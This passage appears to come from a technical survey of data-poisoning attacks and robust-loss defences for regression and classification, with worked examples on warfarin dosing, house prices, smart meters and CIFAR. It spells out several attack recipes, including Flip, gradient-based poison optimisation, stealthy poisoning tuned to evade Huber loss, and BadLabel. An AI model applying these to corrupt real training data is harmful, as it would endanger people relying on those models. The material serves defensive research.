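Suppose a method fits a model to random subsets that each contain as many examples as the model has parameters. With 10% poison and 10 parameters, it needs 11 tries for a 99% chance of drawing at least one subset without poison. With 100 parameters it needs about 173,000, or 11 if only 1% of the data is poisoned. RANSAC, an older method that Jagielski and colleagues compare with TRIM, also relies on random subsets. It fits a model to one subset, counts the examples with large errors, and tries another subset if there are too many.

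MM-estimators, which Miao and colleagues trace to work by Yohai in 1987, fit the model in two stages. The first finds a safe starting fit using a method with a high breakdown point, such as one that minimises a robust measure of the spread of the residuals. The second moves from that fit to a nearby minimum of a redescending loss tuned for efficiency. In the slope example, the median absolute residual is 0 at slope 1 and 0.98 at the poisoned fit, so a first stage that minimises it would choose slope 1. But the first stage is a non-convex problem, and software usually tackles it with random subsets, which again requires heavy computation in high dimensions.

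Filtering the inputs first avoids this problem. *Robust regression with covariate filtering* proves error bounds for both least trimmed squares and Huber regression after the filter described in the previous section. The bound for least trimmed squares is weaker, with a poison term of order ε^(1/2 − 1/k) when the noise has k bounded moments. With k = 4 and 1% poison, that is about 0.3, ignoring constants. The paper adds a step, a robust average of suitably shifted data, that makes the error nearly optimal. It also suggests least trimmed squares as a quick starting point for the Huber fit.

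### Guessing the share of poison

TRIM needs the number of examples to drop as an input, and Jagielski and colleagues gave it the true number. To test what happens when the defender has to guess, Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger (2020), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses*, poisoned three datasets with 4% false examples and ran TRIM with guesses from 0 to 10%. The error on test data rose when the guess was too low, which left poison in the data, or too high, which removed genuine examples.

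Because held-out data may also contain poison, Müller and colleagues choose this setting from the training loss instead of using the usual method of testing each value on held-out data. Their version, iTrim, runs TRIM with increasing guesses of the poisoned fraction and stops when the loss barely changes from one guess to the next. On a medical dataset with 4% poison, the training loss fell by several orders of magnitude as the guess rose to 4% and hardly fell after that.

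The sharp change depends on the attack. The attacker moves each false output to the far end of the allowed range, which creates very large residuals. If the poisoned points had moderate residuals, the loss would fall gradually as TRIM removed them, much as it does with ordinary noise, so there would be no clear point at which to stop.

Overestimating the share of poisoned examples also reduces precision when the data are clean. With normal noise, trimming the 10% of examples with the largest residuals reduces efficiency to 56%, compared with 95% for the usual Huber loss. Trimming half the data, which gives the highest breakdown point, reduces efficiency to 7%, so the analyst needs about 14 times as many examples to match the precision of least squares.

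### Poison that survives, honest data that doesn't

Jagielski and colleagues argue that any poison TRIM keeps must lie close to the legitimate points and so can do little harm. In their experiments TRIM's error was within 1% of the unpoisoned model's, but the argument doesn't hold against every attack. If an attacker replaces a tenth of a large set of normally distributed values with values 1.9σ above the centre, the plain average moves by 0.19σ and the Huber estimate by 0.18σ. TRIM, given the correct share of poison and started from that plain average, moves by 0.31σ, because it keeps all the poison and discards mostly legitimate low values that would have pulled the estimate back.

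Trimming can discard valuable honest data even without an attacker. Hammouda and colleagues tested their method on 2,930 house sales in Ames, Iowa, five of which the dataset's compiler had marked as outliers. Three were partial sales whose prices did not reflect market value. The other two were exceptionally large houses that sold for fairly reasonable prices. A rule based only on residuals cannot separate the two groups, so it can discard the large houses, which are the only evidence in the data of what such houses cost.

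## Experiments on poisoned regression models

Several groups have tested Huber regression on deliberately poisoned data, with opposite results. On a medical dataset, 2% false records barely changed its error. On a dataset of house prices, it did three times worse than a model with no defence. All the attacks in these experiments were indiscriminate, so the results don't directly show how well Huber regression withstands an attack on one chosen prediction.

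### False outputs on real inputs

The favourable result comes from Müller and colleagues, who designed an attack called Flip for an attacker with little knowledge. The attacker doesn't know the model or the training data, but has a smaller dataset from the same domain and knows the range of plausible outputs. Flip works as follows:

1. For each record in the smaller dataset, calculate how far its output could move without leaving the plausible range.
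2. Pick the records whose outputs could move furthest.
3. Copy their inputs unchanged and set each output to the opposite end of the range.

The experiment used records of patients taking warfarin, a blood thinner that is dangerous at too high or too low a dose. The model predicts the right dose for each patient. The dataset came from 59 contributors, who each supplied 1.7% of it on average, so a single dishonest contributor could plausibly supply poison amounting to 2% of the data. The last column of the table shows the change in the number of patients whose predicted dose is within 20% of the correct one.

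| Model | Error, clean data | Error, 2% poison | Patients with an acceptable dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huber regression | 8.40 | 8.46 | up 1% |
| Ridge regression | 8.49 | 10.99 | down 22% |
| Kernel ridge regression | 8.41 | 10.98 | down 21% |
| Small neural network | 10.05 | 12.33 | down 11% |
| Support vector regression | 10.85 | 12.52 | down 14% |

In experiments on 26 datasets with up to 10% poisoned training data, the mean squared error of most models doubled at 4% poison. The exceptions were Huber regression and support vector regression, which both use a loss that grows only linearly for large errors.

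The Flip attack puts very wrong outputs on genuine inputs, which is the kind of corruption Huber loss handles best. It also picks records by their outputs, without regard to their leverage. Cleaning the data with iTrim first lowered the Huber error only from 8.46 to 8.41. Huber loss did nearly as well as trimming against this attack, without requiring a guess about the share of poison.

### An attack that also optimises the inputs

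Two years earlier, Jagielski and colleagues had tested Huber regression against a much stronger attacker, who knows the training data and the model and chooses both the inputs and the outputs of the false records. They used three datasets: warfarin doses, loan interest rates from the lending site Lending Club, and house prices. From each they took about 1,400 records and used a third for training. False records made up 4% to 20% of the training set.

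The attack approximately solves the two-level problem described at the start:

1. Copy some training records at random. Replace each output y, which lies between 0 and 1, with 1 − y, or with 1 − y rounded to 0 or 1.
2. Train the model on the clean and false records together.
3. For one false record, calculate how a small change to it would alter the trained parameters, and through them the model's error.
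4. Move the record a step in the direction that raises the error, keep every value between 0 and 1, and retrain.
5. Go through all the false records in this way until the error stops rising.

Step 3 has an exact formula for linear models. At the trained parameters θ, the gradient of the total loss is zero, and it must remain zero when the false record z changes. Differentiating that condition gives

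dθ/dz = −H⁻¹ · (∂/∂z)∇L

where ∇L is the gradient of the total loss and H is its matrix of second derivatives. The attacker can therefore predict the effect of a change without retraining for every possible one.

Earlier attacks of this type targeted classifiers and moved only the inputs, because a class label can't change by a small step. In regression, moving the outputs as well makes the attack much stronger. With 20% poison in the house-price data, the older method gave LASSO (least squares with a different penalty) a mean squared error of 0.054, while the best version of the new attack gave 0.369. An error of 0.369 corresponds to a typical error of 0.61 on a scale where the cheapest house in the data is 0 and the most expensive is 1. On the warfarin data, 20% poison changed the median patient's predicted dose by 151% under ridge regression.

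The attack did less damage on the loan data, which a straight line fits badly even before poisoning. Jagielski and colleagues suggest that when the clean records lie close to a line, false records can be placed further from them and distort the fit more.

They then tested defences against the strongest version of the attack. For Huber regression they used scikit-learn and took the best result from thresholds of 1.1, 1.25, 1.35, 1.5 and 2 times the fitted noise scale. On house prices, the attack multiplied the error of undefended ridge regression by 60.22. Huber regression's error was 3.28 times that of undefended ridge regression, or about 198 times the clean error. RANSAC reduced the error to 4.66 times the clean value. TRIM, given the true number of false records, stayed within 1% of the clean error.

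### Did the poison look like clean data?

Jagielski and colleagues argue that Huber loss failed because robust statistics removes outliers, while their attacks produce "inliers" with a distribution similar to that of the training set. This is at most part of the explanation.

TRIM selects records only by their residuals. The poisoned records that multiplied the ridge error by 60 did almost no harm after TRIM, so TRIM must have removed most of them. Those records must have had larger residuals than the clean ones, measured from a fit close to the true one. Poisoned records that were hard to distinguish from clean data would have stayed in the training set.

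The poisoned inputs were also unusual. Jagielski and colleagues observe that the most effective poison lies near the corners of the allowed range, where inputs take their lowest or highest values. Their faster attack, StatP, draws records from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as the clean data, but then rounds every input to a corner and every output to 0 or 1. Müller and colleagues point out that real records rarely lie in those corners. They found that a neural network can fit both the corners and the real data. With 10% StatP poison, the network's mean squared error rose only from 0.051 to 0.055. A linear model cannot fit both, so a distant cluster of poison shifts its predictions across the whole input range.

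This suggests that leverage is the cause. As in the earlier slope example, false records with extreme input values can pull the fit so far towards themselves that Huber loss limits the influence of the clean records instead. That would also explain how Huber regression could do worse than squared loss.

The house data are especially vulnerable to leverage. Their 81 columns become 275 inputs once each category of a variable such as neighbourhood has its own 0-or-1 column. With about 467 training records, an unpenalised fit has roughly one coefficient for every two records, so an average record has a leverage of about a half. Many of the columns presumably also represent categories with only a few houses, where a handful of false records can outnumber the genuine ones. *Defending Regression Learners Against Poisoning Attacks* (2020) likewise concludes that robust regression can't withstand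 carefully crafted attacks on high-dimensional data.

The penalty is another possible cause. Jagielski and colleagues chose the ridge penalty by cross-validation, testing different values on held-out records, but they don't say what penalty the Huber model had. The scikit-learn default is very small. With so many coefficients, a model with almost no penalty has a high error even on clean data, and poison can push its coefficients much further. The 3.28 may therefore reflect a weaker penalty as well as the change of loss function. A weaker penalty can't explain the 60-fold rise, which happened to ridge regression with its penalty in place. Separating the two effects would require fitting models with squared loss and Huber loss to the same poisoned data, using the same penalty.

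### Attacks that trade damage for stealth

The 2018 attack makes no effort to hide. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, argue that a real attacker would, because a victim who notices the poison may throw away the whole dataset. They give the attacker a combined objective:

maximise α · (error on clean validation data) − (1 − α) · R

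R measures the risk of detection, and α sets the balance between damage and stealth. The attacker cares only about damage when α = 1 and almost only about stealth when α = 0.1.

To define R, they take the model trained on clean data and shift it up and down by σ, the standard deviation of its residuals. R is the error of the false records around the upper copy multiplied by their error around the lower copy. For a single false record with residual r from the clean model, this gives, apart from a constant,

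R = (r² − σ²)²

The risk is zero at r = ±σ and 64σ⁴ at r = 3σ. A stealthy attacker therefore places false records about one standard deviation from the clean fit, where they still influence the model but look like ordinary noise. The paper also divides both parts of the objective by reference values. Otherwise, the risk term dominates and the poison changes abruptly from extreme to almost invisible as α changes.

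That distance is also convenient for evading Huber loss, whose usual threshold is 1.345σ. Consider the one-number model with normally distributed honest values, and suppose that 30% of the data are false values placed exactly σ above the true centre. The estimates then move as follows:

| Method | Shift of the estimate |
|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.30σ |
| Huber estimate (k = 1.345) | 0.35σ |
| TRIM, given the true share and started from the average | 0.72σ |

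As in the earlier examples with ordinary-looking values, Huber loss caps only honest values and TRIM discards only honest values.

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues found a similar pattern on real data. They used four datasets, covering loans, heart disease, house prices in Boston, and the energy use of household appliances, and replaced up to 45% of the training records with poison. They justify these high shares by noting that many sensors come from the same few suppliers, so one vulnerability can expose many devices. The attacker knows the training data and the model but not the defence, and builds the poison against an undefended model with squared loss.

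Each defence was scored by its gain, the percentage by which it lowers test error relative to the undefended model. For linear models, Huber regression performed poorly at every level of stealth on all the datasets except appliances. When the attack was almost purely stealthy (α = 0.1), most defences had a negative gain, meaning the undefended model was more accurate. Even some attacks that were not designed to be stealthy defeated defences once the poisoned share was above about 15%.

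Some of these failures reflect the settings. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues set TRIM and SEVER, which looks for unusual gradients, to reject 40% of the records whatever the true share of poison, so both discarded a lot of honest data when that share was low. This doesn't explain the failures of Huber regression, which rejects nothing and for which they tried thresholds from 1.1 to 10. The penalty doesn't explain them either, since it was zero for the undefended model and only 0.0001 for Huber regression. The gain is also a relative measure. Stealthy poison does less damage than obvious poison, so a negative gain at α = 0.1 may mean that the defence made a modest error somewhat worse.

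The tests were repeated on neural networks with two hidden layers of 32 and 8 units, using the loan and heart disease data. The attack finds the effect of a false record on a network by training the network for 90 or 100 steps and then working backwards through them. The undefended networks had larger errors under attack than the linear models did, and on the loan data the defences helped the networks less than they helped the linear models.

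### BayesClean

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues propose a defence of their own, BayesClean, which doesn't need a guess about the share of poison. It fits a Bayesian linear regression, a model that gives each prediction a mean μ and a variance

s² = (estimated noise variance) + xᵀΣx

where Σ describes the remaining uncertainty about the coefficients. BayesClean accepts records whose outputs lie close to μ, flags those somewhat further out for inspection, and rejects the rest. The limits are 0.5s and 1.5s on every dataset. (The rule as printed compares |y| with |μ + 0.5s|, which could reject a record lying exactly on the prediction. The accompanying description, of a confidence interval around the mean, implies |y − μ| ≤ 0.5s.) The victim then trains the final model on the accepted records.

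Poisoned records that conflict with the clean data raise the estimated noise variance, which widens the band. The number of rejected records therefore depends on the data. In a simulated example with one input, TRIM started to keep poisoned records once they made up about 24% of the data, even though it was given their number. BayesClean still removed them at 30%. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues suspect that beyond some share, the poison has moved the fit so far that clean records have larger errors than poisoned ones, so a rule that rejects large errors removes the wrong records.

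On the real datasets, BayesClean did better than most rival defences when the share of poison exceeded roughly 20% to 30%, including against stealthy attacks. At lower shares it was only competitive. The rivals were TRIM, SEVER, Proda (which fits models to many small groups of records and keeps the best) and DUTI (which relies on a small set of trusted records). The comparison did not include Huber regression.

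BayesClean can discard most of a clean dataset. In their experiments, Carnerero-Cano and colleagues rejected the flagged records as well as the others. If outputs follow the fitted normal distribution, only 38% lie within half a standard deviation of the mean, so the defence would discard the other 62%.

The band is also centred on the poisoned prediction. In the earlier example with 30% of the values at σ, the fitted mean is 0.30σ and the fitted standard deviation is 0.95σ. The band runs from −0.18σ to 0.78σ, so BayesClean rejects every false value. But the honest values it keeps are those closest to the poisoned mean. Their average is 0.28σ, so removing all the poison hardly improves the estimate.

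On neural networks, BayesClean was competitive in most cases, but its gains were sometimes negative. It still filters with a linear model, which may reject clean records that only a curve would fit. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues did not test it against an attacker who knows about it and could aim to keep poisoned records inside the band. They also scaled the data using the mean and standard deviation of the clean records, which a real defender wouldn't know.

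### Smart meters

Two studies of electricity theft apply robust losses to a much simpler model. Bhattacharjee, Islam and Abedzadeh (2022), in *Robust Anomaly based Attack Detection in Smart Grids under Data Poisoning Attacks*, use readings from 200 houses in Texas. Their detector tracks the ratio between the harmonic and arithmetic means of the readings, which is stable from day to day when the meters report correctly. It adds up recent departures from the normal range and raises an alarm if the sum crosses an upper or a lower limit. It learns each limit by fitting a single constant to the sums from two years of training data.

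The attacker makes some meters under-report consumption during training, so the detector learns limits that are too wide and misses later thefts. The attack is directional, because the attacker wants missed thefts and not extra false alarms, but it doesn't target a particular meter or day. In the simplest version, 20% to 70% of the meters under-report by an average of 50 to 300 watts each for three months. Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured the damage as the value of the electricity that a thief could then steal without triggering an alarm. Cauchy loss, under which an error's influence on the fit fades as the error grows large, reduced this damage more than Huber, absolute or squared loss did.

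When the data was not poisoned, the Cauchy loss produced more false alarms than the other losses. Abedzadeh and Bhattacharjee, in *On the Role of Re-Descending M-estimators in Resilient Anomaly Detection*, report that the same detector averaged 115.5 days between false alarms with the Cauchy loss, 314 with Huber loss, and 364 with absolute or squared loss. Since poisoning is rare, a utility would have to deal with the extra false alarms far more often than it would benefit from the protection.

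The thresholds may explain this difference. Bhattacharjee and colleagues used tuning to choose a Huber threshold of 0.0001 and a Cauchy scale of 0.0002. In a heavily poisoned example from the later study, the learned lower limits were −0.23 and −0.32, depending on the method, so most of the data probably lay hundreds of times the threshold away from the fit. At that distance Huber loss is almost the same as absolute loss, and every day in the training data pulls on the fit with about the same strength. Under the Cauchy loss, the limit settles among the most common values, and rare but genuine extremes have little effect on it, so they cause false alarms.

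Abedzadeh and Bhattacharjee's alternative combines Tukey's biweight with different weights for errors on either side of the limit. It also replaces the usual average of the losses with their harmonic mean, which long periods of poisoning affect less. On data they had not cleaned beforehand, their method had 241 days between false alarms, compared with 234 for Huber loss and 117 for Cauchy. It also allowed the least undetected theft when the attacker had poisoned two, four or six of the 24 months of training data. The new objective isn't smooth, so they try every candidate value, which is practical only because the model learns a single number.

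### Why the results differ

The table compares the tests. The third column gives the number of training records per input feature, a rough measure of how much clean data is available for estimating each coefficient.

| Test | What the attacker falsifies | Records per feature | Largest poisoned share | Huber regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and colleagues, warfarin | Outputs only, to extreme values | 19 | 2% | Error up by less than 1% |
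| Jagielski and colleagues, house prices | Inputs and outputs | 1.7 | 20% | 3.28 times the undefended error |
| Carnerero-Cano and colleagues, loans, heart disease, Boston | Inputs and outputs | 38, 57 and 19 | 45% | Poor |
| Carnerero-Cano and colleagues, appliances | Inputs and outputs | 617 | 45% | Better than on the other three |
| Bhattacharjee and colleagues, smart meters | Meter readings | No input features | About 12% of days | Less protection than Cauchy loss |

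The attacker's control of the inputs is the explanation that best fits the results. Huber regression did well on the warfarin data with only 19 records per feature, so it can work with little clean data when the inputs are genuine. It did badly with two or three times as many records per feature when the attacker could choose the inputs. The appliances data suggest that a lot of clean data per coefficient can partly make up for this, but they are only one dataset.

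The studies poisoned such different shares of the data that their results are hard to compare. Müller and colleagues stopped at 10% on their wider set of 26 datasets, while the 2026 tests went up to 45%, where theory guarantees little protection from Huber regression even with genuine inputs. The size of the false residuals also varies. Flip makes them as large as the plausible range allows. An attacker could instead keep the real inputs, change more of the outputs by about one standard deviation each, and meet little resistance from Huber loss. None of these studies reports testing this attack.

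The optimised attacks on regression also target models with squared loss, and the tests on Huber regression reuse the same poison. An attacker who expected Huber loss could build the poison against it directly, because the formula in step 3 of the 2018 attack works for any smooth convex loss once the second derivatives of that loss replace those of squared loss.

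## Bounded losses for classification with wrong labels

In regression an attacker can make an output wrong by any amount. In classification a false label is only another of the k classes, so the size of an error depends on how confident the model is. A neural network classifier computes a score for each class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits z₁, …, z_k into probabilities that add up to 1:

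p_j = exp(z_j) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_k))

Let p, without a subscript, be the probability that the model gives to the recorded label. A p close to zero corresponds to a large residual.

The standard classification loss is cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the recorded label. It has no upper limit, but when the model confidently disagrees with the label, it grows only in proportion to the gap between the logits, much as Huber loss does with a large residual. Its slope with respect to the recorded label's logit never exceeds 1 in size, so ordinary classifiers already have the kind of cap that Huber loss adds to regression. Bounded losses go further and, like redescending losses, let the slope shrink as p approaches zero.

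### The pull on the logit

If a model gives an example's recorded label probability p, the gradient of the loss with respect to that label's logit is the slope of the loss with respect to p, multiplied by p(1 − p), the rate at which p changes with the logit. For cross-entropy the slope is 1/p in size, so the gradient is 1 − p in size. The table compares cross-entropy with three bounded losses.

| Loss | Formula | Pull at p = 0.01 | Pull at p = 0.5 | Pull at p = 0.9 |
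|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | −log p | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Absolute error | 1 − p | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Generalised cross-entropy (q = 0.7) | (1 − p^q)/q | 0.04 | 0.31 | 0.09 |
| Partially Huberised (τ = 10) | −log p if p > 1/τ, otherwise log τ + 1 − τp | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

Absolute error adds up the differences between the predicted probabilities and a perfect answer, which gives 2 − 2p, and the table uses half of that. Generalised cross-entropy approaches cross-entropy as q shrinks to zero and equals absolute error at q = 1. The partially Huberised loss follows cross-entropy until p falls to 1/τ and then continues along the tangent, so it never exceeds log τ + 1, which is 3.3 for τ = 10.

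Suppose a trained model gives a probability of 0.9 to the label of each of 99 correctly labelled examples, and 0.01 to the label of one wrongly labelled example. The wrongly labelled example's gradient with respect to its label's logit is a tenth the size of the other 99 combined under cross-entropy, but only about a thousandth under absolute error.

The same weakening of influence also slows learning. With 100 classes, an untrained network gives each class a probability of about 0.01, so under absolute error every example starts with about a hundredth of the influence it would have under cross-entropy, whether its label is right or wrong. Difficult examples with correct labels keep this weak influence the longest.

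### Why random label errors cancel out

Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry (2017) prove in *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks* that some losses tolerate a great deal of random error in the labels. They call a loss symmetric if, for any prediction, its values over all k possible labels add up to the same constant C. Absolute error is symmetric because the sum of 1 − p_j over the classes is always k − 1, whereas the sum for cross-entropy changes with the prediction.

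Suppose each label is wrong with probability η, and a wrong label is equally likely to be any of the other k − 1 classes. Let L be the loss of a prediction on the correct label. The losses on the other labels add up to C − L, so the expected loss on the noisy label is

(1 − η) · L + (η/(k − 1)) · (C − L) = Cη/(k − 1) + (1 − ηk/(k − 1)) · L

The first term on the right is a constant. If the factor in front of L is positive, which means η < (k − 1)/k, the parameters that minimise the average loss on the noisy labels also minimise it on the clean ones. With 10 classes, this holds for any error rate below 90%.

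Random errors at rate η have the same effect as replacing the labels of a share ηk/(k − 1) of the examples with labels drawn at random from all k classes. Under a symmetric loss, those examples have an expected loss of C/k whatever the model predicts, so on average they contribute nothing to the gradient. Under cross-entropy, they push every prediction towards equal probabilities for all classes.

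The theorem assumes unlimited data and training that finds the minimum. Ghosh and colleagues tested it on real datasets with 60% of the labels flipped. On handwritten digits, absolute error, which is symmetric, kept 98% accuracy while cross-entropy fell to 59%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in 10 classes, both losses reached 78% with clean labels, but with flipped labels absolute error fell to 53% and cross-entropy to 31%.

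### Where the proof fails for chosen labels

The proof needs all wrong labels to be equally likely so that the average loss on them can be replaced by (C − L)/(k − 1). It also needs η to be the same for every example so that the factor 1 − ηk/(k − 1) can be taken out of the average over the dataset. An attacker who picks the examples and their false labels violates both conditions.

Ghosh and colleagues show that the second condition can be relaxed. If η varies from input to input, a symmetric loss still works as long as η stays below (k − 1)/k at every input and some model has zero loss on the clean data. Because the limit applies to each input, a low error rate over the whole dataset is not enough. For an example that an attacker has certainly flipped, η is 1 and the factor becomes −1/(k − 1), so minimising the loss favours a wrong prediction on that example.

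Suppose CIFAR-10's training set is split evenly between its 10 classes, and an attacker relabels just over half of the cats as dogs. If the relabelled cats look no different from the others, most cat-like images are now labelled "dog", and the best fit under absolute error classifies every cat as a dog. The attacker has lowered the model's accuracy by 10 percentage points by changing about 5% of the labels, even though the loss would tolerate random errors in almost 90% of them.

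If an attacker relabels slightly more than half of the cats as "dog", minimising cross-entropy gives "dog" a probability slightly above a half. Absolute error is minimised by giving all the probability to the most common label, so it gives "dog" a probability of 1. If the attacker relabels only 45% of the cats, minimising absolute error still gives "cat" a probability of 1, while cross-entropy lowers it to 55%.

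### Why convex losses cannot do this

Absolute error is not convex in the logits, which creates the same risk of bad local minima as a redescending loss. A convex loss with the same tolerance must be a straight line. For a linear classifier with two classes and labels y = ±1, let the loss φ(z) depend on the margin z = y(w · x), which is positive when the classifier agrees with the label. Symmetry means that φ(z) + φ(−z) = C, or φ(−z) = C − φ(z). If φ is convex, the left side of the second equation is convex in z and the right side is concave. The two sides are equal, so φ is both convex and concave, and only a straight line is both.

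*Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters* (Long and Servedio, 2009) shows that other convex losses can fail badly. Its theorem covers every smooth convex loss that falls towards zero as the margin grows, including logistic loss, the two-class form of cross-entropy. For any such loss and any random error rate between 0 and 1/2, there is a small dataset that a linear classifier could get entirely right, but on which the classifier that minimises the loss on the noisy labels gets half of the examples wrong.

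The dataset has four examples, all with the correct label +1:

- one at (1, 0)
- one at (γ, 5γ)
- two at (γ, −γ)

Here γ is a small positive number that depends on the loss and the error rate. A classifier that uses only the first coordinate gets all four examples right. For logistic loss with 10% of labels flipped at random, γ = 1/24 is small enough for the theorem to apply. The loss is then lowest at w = (2.78, 4.31), which misclassifies the two examples at (γ, −γ) with a margin of −0.06.

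The flipped copies of (1, 0) cause the failure. Without them, training could make the first weight large enough to give all the small examples a comfortable margin. But a large first weight also makes the classifier very confident on examples whose labels are sometimes false, which adds a large loss. Training raises the second weight instead, because this greatly reduces the loss on the example at (γ, 5γ) and only slightly increases it on each of the two at (γ, −γ). Limiting the size of the weights or stopping training early does not prevent the failure.

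The theorem does not apply to the straight-line loss φ(z) = 1 − z, because this loss has no lower limit. Van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson proposed it in 2015 as the unhinged loss. If the length of w is limited, the loss is smallest when w points in the direction of the average of y · x over the data. Random flips at rate η multiply this average by 1 − 2η and leave its direction unchanged. But *The perils of being unhinged* (Long and Servedio, 2021) gives a dataset that a line separates perfectly and on which this classifier gets half of the examples wrong even with clean labels. The unhinged loss also gives every input its full weight, so a single very long poisoned input can turn w around.

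Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2023), in *Random Classification Noise does not defeat All Convex Potential Boosters*, attribute the original failure to the linear classifier rather than the loss. For example, a model that can give every input its own probabilities minimises cross-entropy by predicting how often each label occurs, which is 1 − η for the correct class and η/(k − 1) for each of the others. The correct class still gets the highest probability whenever η < (k − 1)/k, the same limit as for symmetric losses.

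Large neural networks come close to having this freedom, but it also lets them memorise individual wrong labels in a finite training set. A bounded loss helps them mainly by reducing the influence of wrong labels they have not yet memorised.

### Clipping the gradient and clipping the probability

*Can Gradient Clipping Mitigate Label Noise?* (Menon, Rawat and colleagues, 2020) shows that, for a linear classifier trained on one example at a time, gradient clipping is equivalent to a Huber-like change to the loss, as it is in regression. The changed loss is still convex and still falls to zero for large margins, so Long and Servedio's theorem applies to it.

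If the loss gradient with respect to the logit is capped at 0.5 in magnitude, an example whose label the model gives probability p = 0.01 has a gradient of magnitude 0.5 instead of 0.99. That is still as large as the gradient for an example about which the model is undecided (p = 0.5).

The partially Huberised loss comes from clipping at a different point in the calculation. The size of cross-entropy's gradient with respect to the logit is the product of 1/p and p(1 − p). Menon and colleagues cap only the 1/p, at τ, so the gradient goes to zero as p does. *Optimized Gradient Clipping for Noisy Label Learning* (2024) draws the same distinction between clipping on the logits, which still lets outliers influence the gradient, and clipping on the probabilities, which bounds their effect.

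The guarantee for the partially Huberised loss is weaker than the one for symmetric losses. If label errors are uniformly random, it ensures that the best model for the clean data also has a loss on the noisy data within a constant of the lowest possible. It does not directly limit the number of classification mistakes.

The partially Huberised loss also reduces the effect of extreme inputs. For a linear model, Menon and colleagues prove that an example's influence on the parameters vanishes as its input vector grows longer, unless the input lies exactly on the decision boundary. They tested this with 10,000 ordinary points centred on 1 and 50 outliers centred on −200 with the same label. The outliers moved the best weight to zero for logistic loss and its Huberised version, but hardly affected it for the partially Huberised loss.

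But training may not find that weight. Suppose there are 100 outliers instead of 50, all the ordinary points lie at exactly 1, τ is 2, and training starts from a weight of zero. Each outlier pulls with a strength of 0.5 × 200 = 100, so their total pull is 10,000, against 5,000 from the ordinary points. The weight settles near −0.005, where the classifier gets every ordinary point wrong, although a large positive weight would have a much lower loss. Training with Tukey's biweight got stuck in the same way in the slope example.

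### Results with random flips

Menon and colleagues also trained a large image network on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, after flipping labels uniformly at random. The table gives percentage accuracy on clean test images.

| Loss | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, 60% flipped | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, 60% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 92.4 | 40.6 | 66.6 | 11.4 |
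| Cross-entropy with ordinary clipping | 88.3 | 44.2 | 28.8 | 9.0 |
| Absolute error | 91.3 | 69.3 | 12.1 | 3.6 |
| Generalised cross-entropy | 91.7 | 60.0 | 70.1 | 29.9 |
| Partially Huberised cross-entropy | 91.6 | 72.2 | 66.2 | 18.5 |

Ordinary clipping gave little or no protection. Models trained with absolute error, the only loss in the table with the full guarantee, hardly learned CIFAR-100, even from clean labels. The two compromise losses did best overall. Menon and colleagues chose τ for each dataset by accuracy on validation data with 60% of labels flipped, which somewhat favours their own loss in the 60% columns.

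In this study, absolute error gave 9.6% accuracy on handwritten digits with 60% of labels flipped, which is no better than guessing. Ghosh and colleagues reported 98% for essentially the same loss, but with different networks and training settings. The theorem establishes where the minimum is, but not whether a particular training run will reach it.

### Labels that an attacker chose

Random flips are the easy case for a bounded loss. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *BadLabel*, built a harder one by choosing which labels to flip:

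1. Train a network on the clean data for 120 passes.
2. After each pass, update a score for every pairing of an image with a class. The score falls fastest for the classes that the network finds least likely.
3. Pick the images that have the lowest score for any class, up to the number of labels to be flipped.
4. Give each of those images the class with its lowest score.

The attack therefore tends to relabel typical images, far from the boundaries between classes, and to give similar images the same false label. These labels form clusters that a network can learn as easily as real classes.

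Zhang and colleagues then trained 11 methods designed for noisy labels, along with ordinary cross-entropy training. The table gives some of their results on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels wrong, as the best test accuracy reached during training. Errors on ambiguous images imitate those of human labellers, who make most of their mistakes on images that are hard to classify.

| Method | Random flips | Errors on ambiguous images | Crafted flips |
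|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cross-entropy | 79.9 | 78.9 | 58.8 |
| Peer Loss | 87.1 | 81.1 | 55.8 |
| DivideMix | 95.1 | 85.8 | 58.4 |
| SOP | 95.6 | 83.3 | 66.3 |
| ProMix | 97.0 | 91.3 | 48.4 |

Against crafted flips, most of the methods did no better than ordinary training, and ProMix, the best against random flips, did worse. With 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of labels flipped this way, ordinary training reached test accuracies of 77%, 59%, 40% and 18%. These figures are close to the share of labels that were still correct, as if the network had learned the false labelling and applied it to the test images.

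DivideMix fails for much the same reason as trimmed losses do in regression. It treats high-loss examples as probably mislabelled, discards their labels, and trains on those images without labels. This works on random flips because networks learn consistent patterns before they memorise exceptions. With BadLabel, however, the false labels tended to have lower losses than the correct ones after five passes over the data, so DivideMix keeps the false labels.

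Bounded losses should have the same weakness, because they reduce the influence of labels to which the model currently assigns low probability. If the network learns the false labels first, those low-probability labels are the correct ones. This is an inference, because the 11 methods did not include absolute error, generalised cross-entropy or the partially Huberised loss.

The paper's own defence, Robust DivideMix, uses the fact that early in training, a small change to the labels in the direction that raises the loss raises it much more for false labels than for true ones. The method uses this difference to pick out a mostly clean set, then treats the other images as unlabelled. It reached 86.7% accuracy against the 40% crafted flips and 76.5% against 60%. It was less accurate than DivideMix on some ordinary noise, such as 80% random flips, where it reached 61.6% against DivideMix's 82.0%.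 The crafted flips were designed against ordinary training, so the results do not show how well the defence would work against an attacker who expected it.

These shares are far larger than most attackers could manage, but much less poison can be enough if the attacker also writes the inputs. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) studies defenders who remove outliers and then fit a classifier to the remaining data. When the task was classifying film reviews as positive or negative, adding 3% poison raised the test error from 12% to 23% despite the outlier removal. Two image datasets in the study resisted attack under a simple defence of this kind.

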